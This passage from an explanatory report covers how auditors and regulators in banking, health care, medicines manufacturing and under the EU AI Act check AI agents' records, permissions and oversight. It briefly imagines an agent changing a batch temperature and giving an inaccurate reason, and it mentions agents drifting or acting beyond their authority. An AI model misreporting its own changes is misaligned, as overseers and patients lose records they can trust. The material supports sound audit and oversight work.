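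*Human controls.* The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight that firms often confuse. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. In the illustration, staff are in the loop for credits above $1,000. For smaller credits, they are on the loop only if someone watches the credits as they are issued and can stop them. A monthly report on credits already paid is a useful check but meets neither definition.

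The framework brings back some model risk principles. According to Morrison Foerster, these principles may be instructive for AI systems, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to how fast the system changes, how much its results vary from run to run, and how much it depends on a vendor that keeps updating the model. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For example, if an agent handles 99.9% of disputes correctly, the remaining 0.1% could all come from customers who write in the same language.

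The resilience component also covers agents that the bank doesn't own. A customer's AI assistant might file disputes through the bank's website, perhaps hundreds at a time. An audit of only the bank's own agent could miss how this traffic affects the staff who review the harder cases.

*Assurance*, the last pillar, is the closest to an auditor's work. The OCC describes its purpose as providing evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively", which is what auditors mean by operating effectiveness. A successful test of the $1,000 limit on launch day shows only that the limit worked that day, so the bank needs records from the whole period.

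Testing is one source of such evidence. Its range, rigour, frequency and independence may depend on how material the use is, so a bank might rerun a full set of disputes whenever it changes the payment agent's instructions but test the drafting assistant once a year. Documentation and auditability form a separate component. They are needed because tests show only how an agent behaves on chosen cases. When a customer complains about a claim the agent rejected in June, the bank needs the record of that case, and testing cannot recreate it if nobody kept the trace.

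Internal audit and independent challenge share a component but are different tasks. A specialist provides challenge by disputing the agent's risk tier before launch, and an internal auditor later checks whether the specialist had the necessary information and whether the product team responded. If the April guidance's division of labour applies to agents, internal auditors at the illustrative bank wouldn't retest the language model themselves. They would check that the testers had covered the version in use, and review a sample of disputes to see whether the records explain each result.

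Most of the framework uses "may" and "could", so auditors can't treat those parts as requirements. But Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider. Banks will probably prepare answers to it, and some will copy parts into their own policies, where auditors can use them as criteria.

According to the law firm's summary, AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. It can make them harder to meet, because a complex, opaque and fast system makes it harder to see how a rule applies or to notice a breach. An auditor of the transfer-dispute agent would therefore start with the law on disputed transfers and use the OCC's components to decide where to look for failures.

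### State examiners and brokerage supervisors

The OCC supervises national banks, including the country's largest, but Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published a guide to inspecting AI in September. The guide gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers to apply. Many state-supervised banks are far below the $30 billion mark at which the federal agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant, so an examiner using the guide may be the first outsider to ask a small bank about its agents. Internal auditors can use the document list as a test by requesting the same documents and seeing how long staff take to produce them.

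The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms. In a section on AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them, and that tasks with many steps could be hard to trace or explain. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require a person's approval, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. The report created no new obligations, and FINRA's existing rules on supervision apply whatever technology a firm uses. FINRA and the OCC have different rules but much the same concerns about permissions, approvals and records.

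### Singapore and the United Kingdom

In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The draft explicitly covers generative AI and agents. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. MAS guidelines aren't law, but how well an institution follows them can affect the regulator's assessment of its risk. This gives them more force than the OCC's framework, which banks can ignore, at least on paper.

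In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, published principles on model risk in 2023. Their definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, whereas the US definition requires numerical estimates. The principles could therefore cover a language model that sorts complaints into categories, and unlike SR 26-2, they do not exclude generative AI. Banks must also make a senior manager responsible for overall model risk management.

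The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how UK firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing duties, including a requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. An auditor of the illustrative agent in London would have a binding but broad criterion for every rejected claim. Before testing, the auditor and the bank would have to agree on what counts as a good outcome for a customer whose claim is false.

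### Discretion or firm rules

US regulators defend discretion by pointing to the pace of change. The OCC calls its framework a living document and expects to revise it as the technology, its uses and examiners' understanding develop. A handbook for examiners is easier to revise than a regulation. Even the critical article in American Banker partly supports this argument. According to the article, SR 11-7 suited statistical models that gave the same output for the same input, but banks that tried to apply it rigidly to language models were unsure what would count as compliance, which slowed careful and careless projects alike. The American Bankers Association, the industry's lobby, welcomed the new guidance for leaving room for responsible innovation.

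The same article criticizes the April guidance for dropping a framework that didn't fit without replacing it. The OCC's November framework only partly meets that objection. It gives examiners a structure for their questions, but banks still have no standard for judging whether their answers are good enough. Two examiners could reasonably disagree about whether the same agent was adequately tested.

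Another worry is that guidance can become a rule by a different route. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The article argues that SR 26-2 repeats the pattern. The agencies now state that departures from the guidance won't bring criticism, which weakens the comparison. But examiners can still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results, and they may see an unsafe practice if the bank has no answer.

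Some critics want legislation. Federal agencies had spent the year putting agents outside their guidance, and *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely, even without new rules.

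That argument depends on examiners having the time and authority to use their tools, and both are shrinking. In September, OCC head Jonathan Gould said he was limiting the number of days examiners can spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). Regulators have also raised the threshold for issuing and escalating criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap those policies because they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse. A limit on days may lead examiners to focus on the most important systems, as the OCC intends. But reading an agent's traces takes longer than reading its policy, so a hurried examiner is likely to read only the policy.

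Firm rules alone wouldn't solve that problem, since a bank can satisfy a rule on paper too. American Banker notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had an internal audit department, and both companies collapsed in accounting scandals. Many banks now have an AI committee and a list of approved tools, but according to the article, few can prove that staff keep to the list. It cites a Deloitte survey in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. The survey covers companies in general, and "mature" is a loose term, but the gap makes it doubtful that firms will build adequate controls unprompted.

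The two sides may be arguing about different parts of the problem. Methods for testing agents change quickly, and a regulation that prescribed one in 2026 could be obsolete within a year or two. Requirements to keep a complete inventory of agents, name a person responsible for each, and record every payment an agent makes would last longer, because none of them depends on how the underlying model works. They would also give auditors definite criteria, which American banks now mostly write for themselves.

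## What must be shown in health care, in medicines and under the EU AI Act?

US bank regulators let banks decide most of what they record about an agent's work. Hospitals and drug manufacturers have less freedom, because binding rules already require certain records from their computer systems, whether or not those systems use AI. The EU AI Act adds duties specific to AI, but the most demanding ones don't apply until December 2027.

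### Patient records under HIPAA

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It protects electronic information that can identify a patient. The rule therefore covers any agent that opens a patient's chart, even one that only books appointments. A vendor that hosts the agent usually has to follow it too.

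The audit controls provision, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic protected health information. A hospital that logs every access but never examines the logs violates this provision. A related provision requires the hospital to review audit logs and access reports regularly. Neither provision lists the events to log or defines "regularly". The hospital must decide both based on its own risk analysis, and the auditor can then use its written policy as audit criteria.

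The same part of the rule lets a hospital grant access to software programs as well as people, and requires a unique name or number for each user. Suppose a nurse asks an agent to draft a referral letter, and the agent opens eleven charts with similar names before it finds the right patient. If the agent uses the nurse's account, the log will show that the nurse opened eleven charts. If it uses an account shared by all the hospital's agents, the log won't show who asked for the letter. To answer a patient's complaint, the hospital needs one record that links the agent's own identity, the requester and the task. It also needs to log access to the agent's memory, because a memory that holds notes about a patient is another system containing protected information.

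Failing to examine logs can be expensive. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million to settle a case in which someone had used a former employee's login to open patient records daily for a year, affecting about 80,000 people. Regular log review could have exposed the problem much sooner. Agents make such reviews harder because hospitals often look for staff who open unusually many charts, and an agent may open thousands a day as part of its job. Reviewers would have to check each access against the agent's assigned task.

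The Office for Civil Rights at the US health department enforces the rule, mostly by investigating complaints and reported breaches. It doesn't certify systems in advance, so the hospital has to do the day-to-day checking. The rule fits agents fairly well because it doesn't depend on a particular technology. But it protects information, not the quality of care, so an agent could leave a complete access log and still recommend the wrong dose.

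### When an agent becomes a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law excludes software for administrative support, such as billing and scheduling. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and professionals must be able to review the basis of each recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software. This exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients.

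An agent can go from administrative software to a possible medical device without any change to its model. An agent that books the follow-up appointments doctors order is doing administrative work. If the hospital then lets it read test results and decide which patients are seen first, it is doing part of a clinician's job, and the FDA may regard it as a device. The exclusion for advice also fits agents that act poorly, since a doctor can't review the basis of a recommendation that the agent has already carried out. An auditor should therefore compare the agent's stated purpose with its tools and with what staff actually use it for.

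### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The maker of a medical device normally needs the FDA's permission before selling it, and again before making any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI, which developers update often. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve specified changes in advance, as part of its review of the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on such plans for AI devices is final, but its broader guidance on managing AI device software over its lifetime is still a draft.

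Under the guidance, a manufacturer's plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a change is in the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

Take an invented agent that reads referral letters and recommends which patients a cardiologist should see within two weeks. Its plan could allow the manufacturer to replace the language model with a later version from the same vendor, provided that the instructions, tools and possible recommendations stay the same. The protocol might require the new version to:

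- identify at least 95% of the urgent patients in a set of past referrals that the developers haven't used before;
- reach at least 92% in every age group;
- open no records outside the patient's own file in a test copy of the hospital's system;
- run alongside the old version for a month before it replaces it.

If the new version scores 94% on the first test, the manufacturer can't lower the threshold and release it anyway. It has to keep the old version or make a new submission. The vendor may be about to withdraw the old version, so the plan is only as dependable as the vendor contract. The FDA also wants planned changes to be specific enough to verify, which is difficult when the manufacturer has to describe the risks of a model that doesn't exist yet.

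The FDA expects changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use, so the plan can cover some new tools but not others. The manufacturer could plan to add a tool that reads blood results from a named laboratory system, and test whether the extra data improves the recommendations. But it would very likely need a new submission to add a tool that orders heart scans, even if that takes only a few lines of code, because the agent would no longer just advise the cardiologist.

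An auditor can check such a plan by matching every version the manufacturer has released to a planned change and a passed test. This works for deliberate changes, but not for a vendor's unannounced update or an agent that gradually changes as its memory fills up, because nobody starts the protocol in those cases. Mirto and colleagues point out that EU law on medical devices makes it mandatory to monitor products after sale. That monitoring may catch some of these changes later.

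### Audit trails in medicines manufacturing

Drug manufacturers must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules meant to ensure the quality of every batch. When a US manufacturer keeps a required record electronically, 21 CFR Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that show when operators created, changed or deleted records. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the manufacturer must keep the trail at least as long as the record. Since 2003 the FDA has chosen not to enforce some of Part 11's requirements on audit trails and validation, but the underlying manufacturing rules still apply.

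The European counterpart is Annex 11 of the EU's GMP guidelines. It asks manufacturers to consider, based on risk, an audit trail of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions. It also requires them to document the reason for each one and to review the trail regularly. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that the annex was last substantively updated in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind.

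Suppose a manufacturer's agent finds a temperature of 73.5°C in a batch record, concludes that an operator reversed two digits, and changes it to 37.5°C. The audit trail must preserve the original value and show when the agent changed it. Annex 11 also requires a reason, but the agent might write "corrected transcription error" even if the tank overheated. An auditor should therefore compare the entry with the sensor's record instead of treating the agent's explanation as evidence.

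Part 11 requires every electronic signature to belong to one individual, so an agent can prepare a batch record but can't sign it as a responsible person. EU law likewise requires a qualified person to certify each batch before sale. These rules make a human responsible, but they don't ensure that the human reads what the agent wrote.

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter sent on 2 April to a drug manufacturer in Michigan. According to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, the company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which the company apparently used without further review. US rules make a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting such documents. The inspectors also found that the company hadn't validated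 its manufacturing process, so it had no proper evidence that the process would consistently produce drugs of the required quality. The company has since stopped making drugs.

The FDA expected the company to review the AI-written documents, but didn't object to them as such. A signature on each document would be weak evidence of review, so an auditor would also want to see rejection rates and review times. The auditor should also check the documents against the rules independently, because reviewers who only read what the agent produced may miss a required step that it left out.

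### The draft EU annex on AI

European regulators published a draft of Annex 22, their first GMP guidance devoted to AI, in July 2025. It covers models that don't change in use and that always give the same output for the same input. Bioprocess Online (2025) quotes the draft as stating that models that keep learning "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft applies the same restriction to generative AI and large language models, and it would apply even to a language model with frozen parameters. Critical applications are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as deciding whether a batch passes inspection. For less critical work, such as drafting training material, the draft allows language models if qualified staff take responsibility for the output.

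Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, explains why the draft's tests are a poor fit for language models. Manufacturers would have to prove that the test data were independent of the training data, but they usually don't know what a vendor's model was trained on. They would have to show which features of the input led to a result, whereas a language model's explanation is a rationalisation written afterwards. They would also need reliable confidence scores to decide when to involve a person, but a language model's probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true. A manufacturer can work around the first problem by testing on new, private batch records. The other two are harder to solve.

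The restriction may not last. The draft received about 1,300 comments and is being revised, according to a note from a February meeting between the European Medicines Agency and industry (EMA, 2026). Many respondents wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use instead of prohibiting a technology, according to GMP Publishing. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* was aimed at organisations involved in manufacturing medicines, so this preference is unsurprising and doesn't show that the technology is safe enough.

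The agency responded to the request by holding a workshop with experts on 30 June and 1 July 2026. In its announcement of the event, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain invented data, and how to keep them validated when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight is enough, and about guardrails that run on a supplier's systems, where a manufacturer may not see changes or be able to send in an auditor.

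IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide last updated on 19 October, still describes Annex 22 as a draft, so an auditor can't yet report a departure from it as a breach. A European manufacturer that uses an agent for a critical decision must still meet Annex 11, including its requirement to validate computer systems, and would have to convince national inspectors at the plant that its evidence is good enough. The draft strongly suggests how sceptical those inspectors might be.

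### Which uses are high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act does not define "agent". An agent still fits the Act's broad definition of an AI system. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Others fall on the deployer, who uses the system. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

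A system can be high-risk under the Act because of its purpose or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the purposes. In finance, they include assessing people's creditworthiness and setting the price of life and health insurance. In health care, they include deciding who is eligible for public health services and sorting emergency patients by urgency. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it.

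The transfer-dispute agent in the running example would probably not be high-risk, because it doesn't assess whether customers can repay a loan and the Act excludes fraud detection from the credit category. However, Nannini and colleagues warn that a customer-service agent can become high-risk if a firm integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. This could happen if the bank lowered the credit scores of customers whose claims the agent had rejected. Even if the agent isn't high-risk, the Act has required since August 2026 that customers be told when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

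General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they have so many uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May. Under these guidelines, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

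*Mind The Gap: How The Technical Mechanism Of Agentic AI Outpace Global Legal Frameworks* (2026) objects that a fixed "intended purpose" can't describe a system that finds new ways to reach its goals. The objection is partly right, but a new method isn't always a new purpose. An agent that investigates fraud by an unexpected method is still investigating fraud. The difficulty comes when the method itself has legal consequences, for instance if the agent starts to infer customers' income. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory gives an auditor more to check than a statement of purpose does.

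### What a provider must record and control

A high-risk system must automatically log events throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and significant changes, and monitor how the system works in use. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the Act doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. A provider could therefore keep logs it could alter without leaving a trace, which makes them weaker evidence in a dispute.

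The EU AI Act sets two retention periods that people often confuse. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. It must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Deployers have the same minimum for logs under their control. Other laws can require longer retention, and banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law requires.

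Suppose a lender that isn't subject to longer retention rules starts to use a credit agent in January 2028. The agent rejects an applicant in February, and the applicant complains in October. The lender will still have the documents that describe the agent's design, which it must keep until January 2038. But it may have deleted the trace of the rejection, if it judged six months to be enough. The documents can show an auditor how the agent was supposed to decide, but not why it rejected this applicant. A lender that expects complaints after six months should keep its traces longer.

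*Human oversight.* The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and authority. A stop button is not much use if an agent sends fifty rejection letters before anyone reads the first, so the auditor should find out which actions staff can still prevent or reverse by the time they see them.

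For quality management, the provider needs written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incidents and changes to the system. An ISO management-system certificate can serve as partial evidence. Following these procedures matters as much as designing them well. If a procedure requires a risk review before the agent gets a new tool, the auditor can list the tools added over a year and ask for the review of each one.

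Nannini and colleagues identify minimising an agent's permissions "outside the generative model" as a specific problem for agents. Instructing a credit agent not to open medical files is a weak control because the model may not follow the instruction, whereas giving the agent an account that can't open those files enforces the limit whatever the model does.

The Act gives auditors few numerical thresholds. For instance, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify one. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) used data on 1,000 German credit applicants to test software that turns compliance checks into machine-readable records. They had to choose their own thresholds, and took their limit for unequal outcomes between men and women from a US rule of thumb on employment discrimination. The data passed that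 check but failed the one for age, with a ratio of 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50. A lender could choose a different minimum, so the auditor has to assess the reasons for the threshold as well as the result.

Much of the information a provider needs belongs to its suppliers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps the requirement for a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and tools. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. When a bank builds a credit agent on an outside model, this agreement is one of the first documents an auditor should ask to see.

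### Who assesses conformity, and from when

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, someone must assess whether it conforms to the Act. For most of the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider does this itself. Among these uses, only biometric systems may involve an outside assessor, called a notified body. AI in medical devices follows the procedure in medical device law, which often involves a notified body, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. A manufacturer that is allowed to assess its own product can still do so only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

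Self-assessment of a credit agent isn't an independent audit, because nobody outside the bank has to examine the agent before customers encounter it. National authorities, usually the financial supervisor in the case of banks, can investigate later. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that even where the Act calls for a notified body, it does not address whether the assessor's own AI tools share a model with the system being assessed. They give notified bodies their highest grade for independence, which they define as appointment and payment by someone other than the audited party. That seems generous, because manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies.

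The July amendment introduced a list of codes that show which kinds of AI each notified body is qualified to assess. Agentic AI appears by name under "other emerging AI technologies". A manufacturer with an agent in its medical device should check that its notified body is designated for the right code. Bodies already approved under product law must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. In the meantime, they can assess AI systems if they meet certain conditions.

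The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said it did so because technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were late. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. One draft standard, on quality management, had completed its public consultation by January 2026, but several others hadn't reached that stage when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April. The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale isn't due until September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

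Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that launches a credit agent in November 2027 may avoid the high-risk duties until it makes a significant design change, and a new model or a powerful new tool could count as one. Banks therefore have a reason to launch early and then postpone improvements, including some that would make the agent safer. If a bank relies on the exemption, its auditor should ask for a record of every change since the relevant date and the bank's reasons for considering each one minor.

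### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The authors reason that a provider that can't trace how its agent has changed can't tell whether it needs a new assessment. It also can't show that the agent has remained accurate throughout its life, as the Act requires.

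In January, a credit agent that keeps notes on earlier cases might ask self-employed applicants for two years of accounts. By June, its notes could have led it to ask for three years and reject applicants who can't provide them, even though nobody has changed the model or the instructions. The bank can find out when the change occurred and what caused it only if it has saved each version of the notes and rerun the same test applications every month.

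The conclusion applies only to agents that drift untraceably. The Act provides for some systems to adapt after deployment. If the provider plans for certain changes and documents them at the first assessment, they don't count as substantial modifications, much as under the FDA's change control plans. A bank could fix the model version, limit what the agent may remember and set bounds on how far its decisions can move. Run-to-run variation in an agent's answers to the same question isn't drift.

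This conclusion is open to challenge because no court has decided the point, the standards are unfinished, and the paper predates the July amendment. But the amendment changed the dates, not the basic requirements for logging and accuracy. A more serious difficulty for providers is that complete traces don't automatically reveal drift. Each decision in June may look reasonable on its own, and the change appears only when June is compared with January. Research offers limited help, since Mirto and colleagues found few papers on whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time.

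Under this argument, providers can therefore still offer high-risk agents, but they must define in advance what change is acceptable and then look for change. An auditor would treat the lack of any earlier baseline as a serious finding, even if every recent case looked correct.

| Regime | What triggers it | What record it requires | Who checks | Fit with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health care | Access to patient data; for device rules, a medical purpose | Access logs and their review; for devices, evidence that changes followed the approved plan | The hospital and the Office for Civil Rights; the FDA for devices | Good for tracking access; weak for changes nobody planned |
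| Medicines manufacturing | Electronic records that GMP rules require | Audit trails that preserve earlier entries; in the EU, reasons for changes | The manufacturer's quality staff and government inspectors | Good for tracking changes to records; unsettled for critical decisions by language models |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk purpose or a regulated product | Technical documentation for ten years; logs for at least six months | The provider for most Annex III uses; often a notified body for medical devices; public authorities afterwards | Covers the whole system, but drift is hard to assess and standards are unfinished |

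## Which professional standards bind the auditor?

HIPAA, the GMP rules and the EU AI Act set duties for firms that use agents. They contain little about how an auditor should check that firms meet those duties, so auditors follow the standards of their own professions. These standards govern the auditor's work, for instance by requiring enough evidence before a conclusion. People often confuse them with audit criteria, which apply to the organisation under audit.

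A bank might announce an audit "under ISO 19011 and ISO/IEC 42001". ISO 19011 is guidance on how to audit, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor who interviews one manager and never opens the records falls short of ISO 19011, even if the bank manages its agents perfectly. The bank falls short of ISO/IEC 42001 if it never assesses its agents' risks, and a careful audit doesn't change that. An audit report should name both documents so that readers know which requirements the auditor checked and how thoroughly.

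### Which auditor follows which standard

Internal auditors follow the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect in January 2025. In these standards, "must" marks an unconditional requirement and "should" a preferred practice. IT auditors who hold the CISA certificate must also follow the IT Audit Framework (ITAF) of ISACA, which issues the certificate. That duty applies to the person rather than the employer, so a bank's internal auditor with a CISA must follow both.

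Accountants who give assurance on something other than financial statements generally use ISAE 3000. Other professionals can claim to follow it only if they meet ethical and quality-management rules at least as demanding as the accountants' own. In the United States, accountants use the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A SOC 2 report comes from an examination under the AICPA's standards and covers the controls at a service organisation, a firm that runs systems or processes for other firms.

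ISO 19011 gives non-binding recommendations to anyone who audits a management system, such as a bank's quality staff or a drug manufacturer that checks a supplier. Bodies that certify organisations must follow the rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025).

Financial statement audits have separate standards on evidence, ISA 500 internationally and AS 1105 for companies listed in the United States. These standards are relevant to an agent only where its actions affect the firm's accounts. The transfer-dispute agent handles 10,000 cases a year and can grant at most $1,000 in each, so it can post at most $10 million a year in credits on its own authority. The financial auditor of a very large bank could reasonably treat that sum as immaterial. But a compliance auditor may find that even a few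 late credits broke the law, whatever their size.

The financial standards matter more when an agent produces figures that reach the accounts, such as estimates of loan losses, because the auditor must then test whether the figures are accurate and complete. An amendment to AS 1105, in effect for financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, also covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor. The auditor must find out how the company received and processed the information, and then test either the information or the controls over it. An agent that extracts figures from suppliers' invoices is part of that processing.

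### Independence

Internal auditors are employees, so they can be independent of the dispute department but not of the bank. The IIA defines independence as a property of the audit department, which must be free of conditions that could bias its work. Objectivity is an individual auditor's unbiased attitude. One threat to it is self-review bias, the tendency to overlook mistakes in one's own work. The IIA presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, so an employee who moved from the dispute department to internal audit in March couldn't give assurance on the dispute department's agent that September.

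Outside accountants must be independent of the client, and their codes of ethics also treat self-review as a threat. A firm that designed the agent's credit limit would be reviewing its own work if it then gave an opinion on whether the limit was adequate.

The rules for certification bodies are stricter about advice. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 bars these bodies from consulting for their certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also can't carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". They may teach public courses if they stick to generic information, and may point out room for improvement if they don't recommend a specific solution. For example, an auditor can tell a bank that it has no procedure for retiring old agents, but can't write one for it.

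ISO 19011 is the most lenient. It recommends that internal auditors be independent of the activity they audit where practicable, and acknowledges that this may not be possible in small organisations. All these documents treat independence mainly as something an auditor either has or lacks, although Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading it.

### Competence

The IIA's standards allow internal auditors to take on work only if they have or can obtain the necessary skills. Under ISAE 3000, the partner in charge must understand the subject well enough to accept responsibility for the conclusion. The partner can bring in an expert on language models, but must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity and decide whether the work is adequate.

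ISO/IEC's final draft has certification bodies define the knowledge they need for each "technical area". An area can be a type of AI, such as natural language processing, an application, such as fraud detection, or a combination. The audit team must have all the required knowledge between them, but no single auditor needs all of it. The draft's examples of technical areas don't include tool use, permissions or orchestration. A certification body could therefore send experts in natural language processing and fraud detection to a bank whose main risk is that its agent's account has too much access. The list is open, so a careful body can add agents to it.

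### Planning and evidence

All the conduct standards tie the audit plan to risk. For the transfer-dispute agent, an internal auditor would ask which failures could do the most harm, choose the criteria, and plan to spend most of the time on those failures. The IIA requires information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient. ISAE 3000 and the AICPA use nearly the same idea, "sufficient appropriate evidence". ISO 19011 emphasises evidence that someone else could verify and warns that samples leave some uncertainty.

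The IIA has started to issue Topical Requirements, which set mandatory baseline criteria for assurance on particular subjects (Seeuws, 2026, *IPPF Update*). They apply when an auditor provides assurance on a subject identified in the risk assessment, and auditors who omit part of a requirement must document the limitation. The requirement on cybersecurity is already in effect, and others on resilience, bribery, talent management and fraud are in preparation. The 2026 programme listed none on AI. An internal auditor who examines an agent's access rights may therefore have to apply the cybersecurity requirement, but has no equivalent for the agent's decisions.

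ISACA released the fifth edition of ITAF in February 2026, the first update since 2020. It expands the framework to cover AI governance, data analytics, continuous assurance and oversight of automated systems. Its updated sampling guidelines help auditors use newer data tools to design, select and evaluate samples. These changes are useful to an auditor with 10,000 traces to review, but they concern AI and automation in general.

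ISO/IEC 42006 further constrains how certification bodies plan audits by setting mandatory rules on audit time. The final draft bases audit time on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, then allows adjustments. Headcount is a reasonable measure of effort for an ordinary management system, but the adjustments have to compensate for its weaker fit with agents, since five employees could run an agent that handles every dispute at a large bank.

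### Reporting and SOC 2

An internal audit report sets out the objectives, scope, findings and conclusion, usually with management's plan to fix any problems. It goes to managers and the board, not the public. Auditors bound by the IIA's standards must disclose every material fact they know that could affect the organisation's decisions. If they find a breach of law, they must report it to people or bodies with the authority to act, as the law and the firm's policies specify. In a bank, this could mean the compliance department and the board, and in some cases the regulator.

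Accountants' reports identify the criteria and state a conclusion at a given level of assurance. A SOC 2 report also includes management's description of the system and management's signed statement that the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the description and the design of controls on one date. A Type 2 report adds operating effectiveness over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists each test the auditor performed with its result. That list is worth reading because an auditor can give a clean overall opinion and still report individual controls that failed.

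The criteria are the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, so a firm can leave out processing integrity, even though this category is the closest to an agent's work because it concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. The firm also designs its own controls, so one firm can meet a criterion on access by having a manager approve every new permission, and another can meet it by having software remove unused permissions each night.

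A SOC 2 report may leave out much of an agentic system. A firm can exclude controls at its suppliers, such as the company that hosts the language model, as long as the report identifies what is excluded. The report can also list controls that the firm's customers must operate. For example, an agent's vendor may assume that each client will review the agent's permissions every quarter, and a client that doesn't read this part of the report may leave them unreviewed.

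Under a section of the AICPA's standards separate from the one used for SOC 2 reports, an accountant can examine whether a firm complied with specified legal requirements. A bank that wants an outside opinion on its agent's compliance with Regulation E should ask for that kind of examination, because a SOC 2 report isn't an opinion on legal compliance.

### What auditors can check against ISO/IEC 42001

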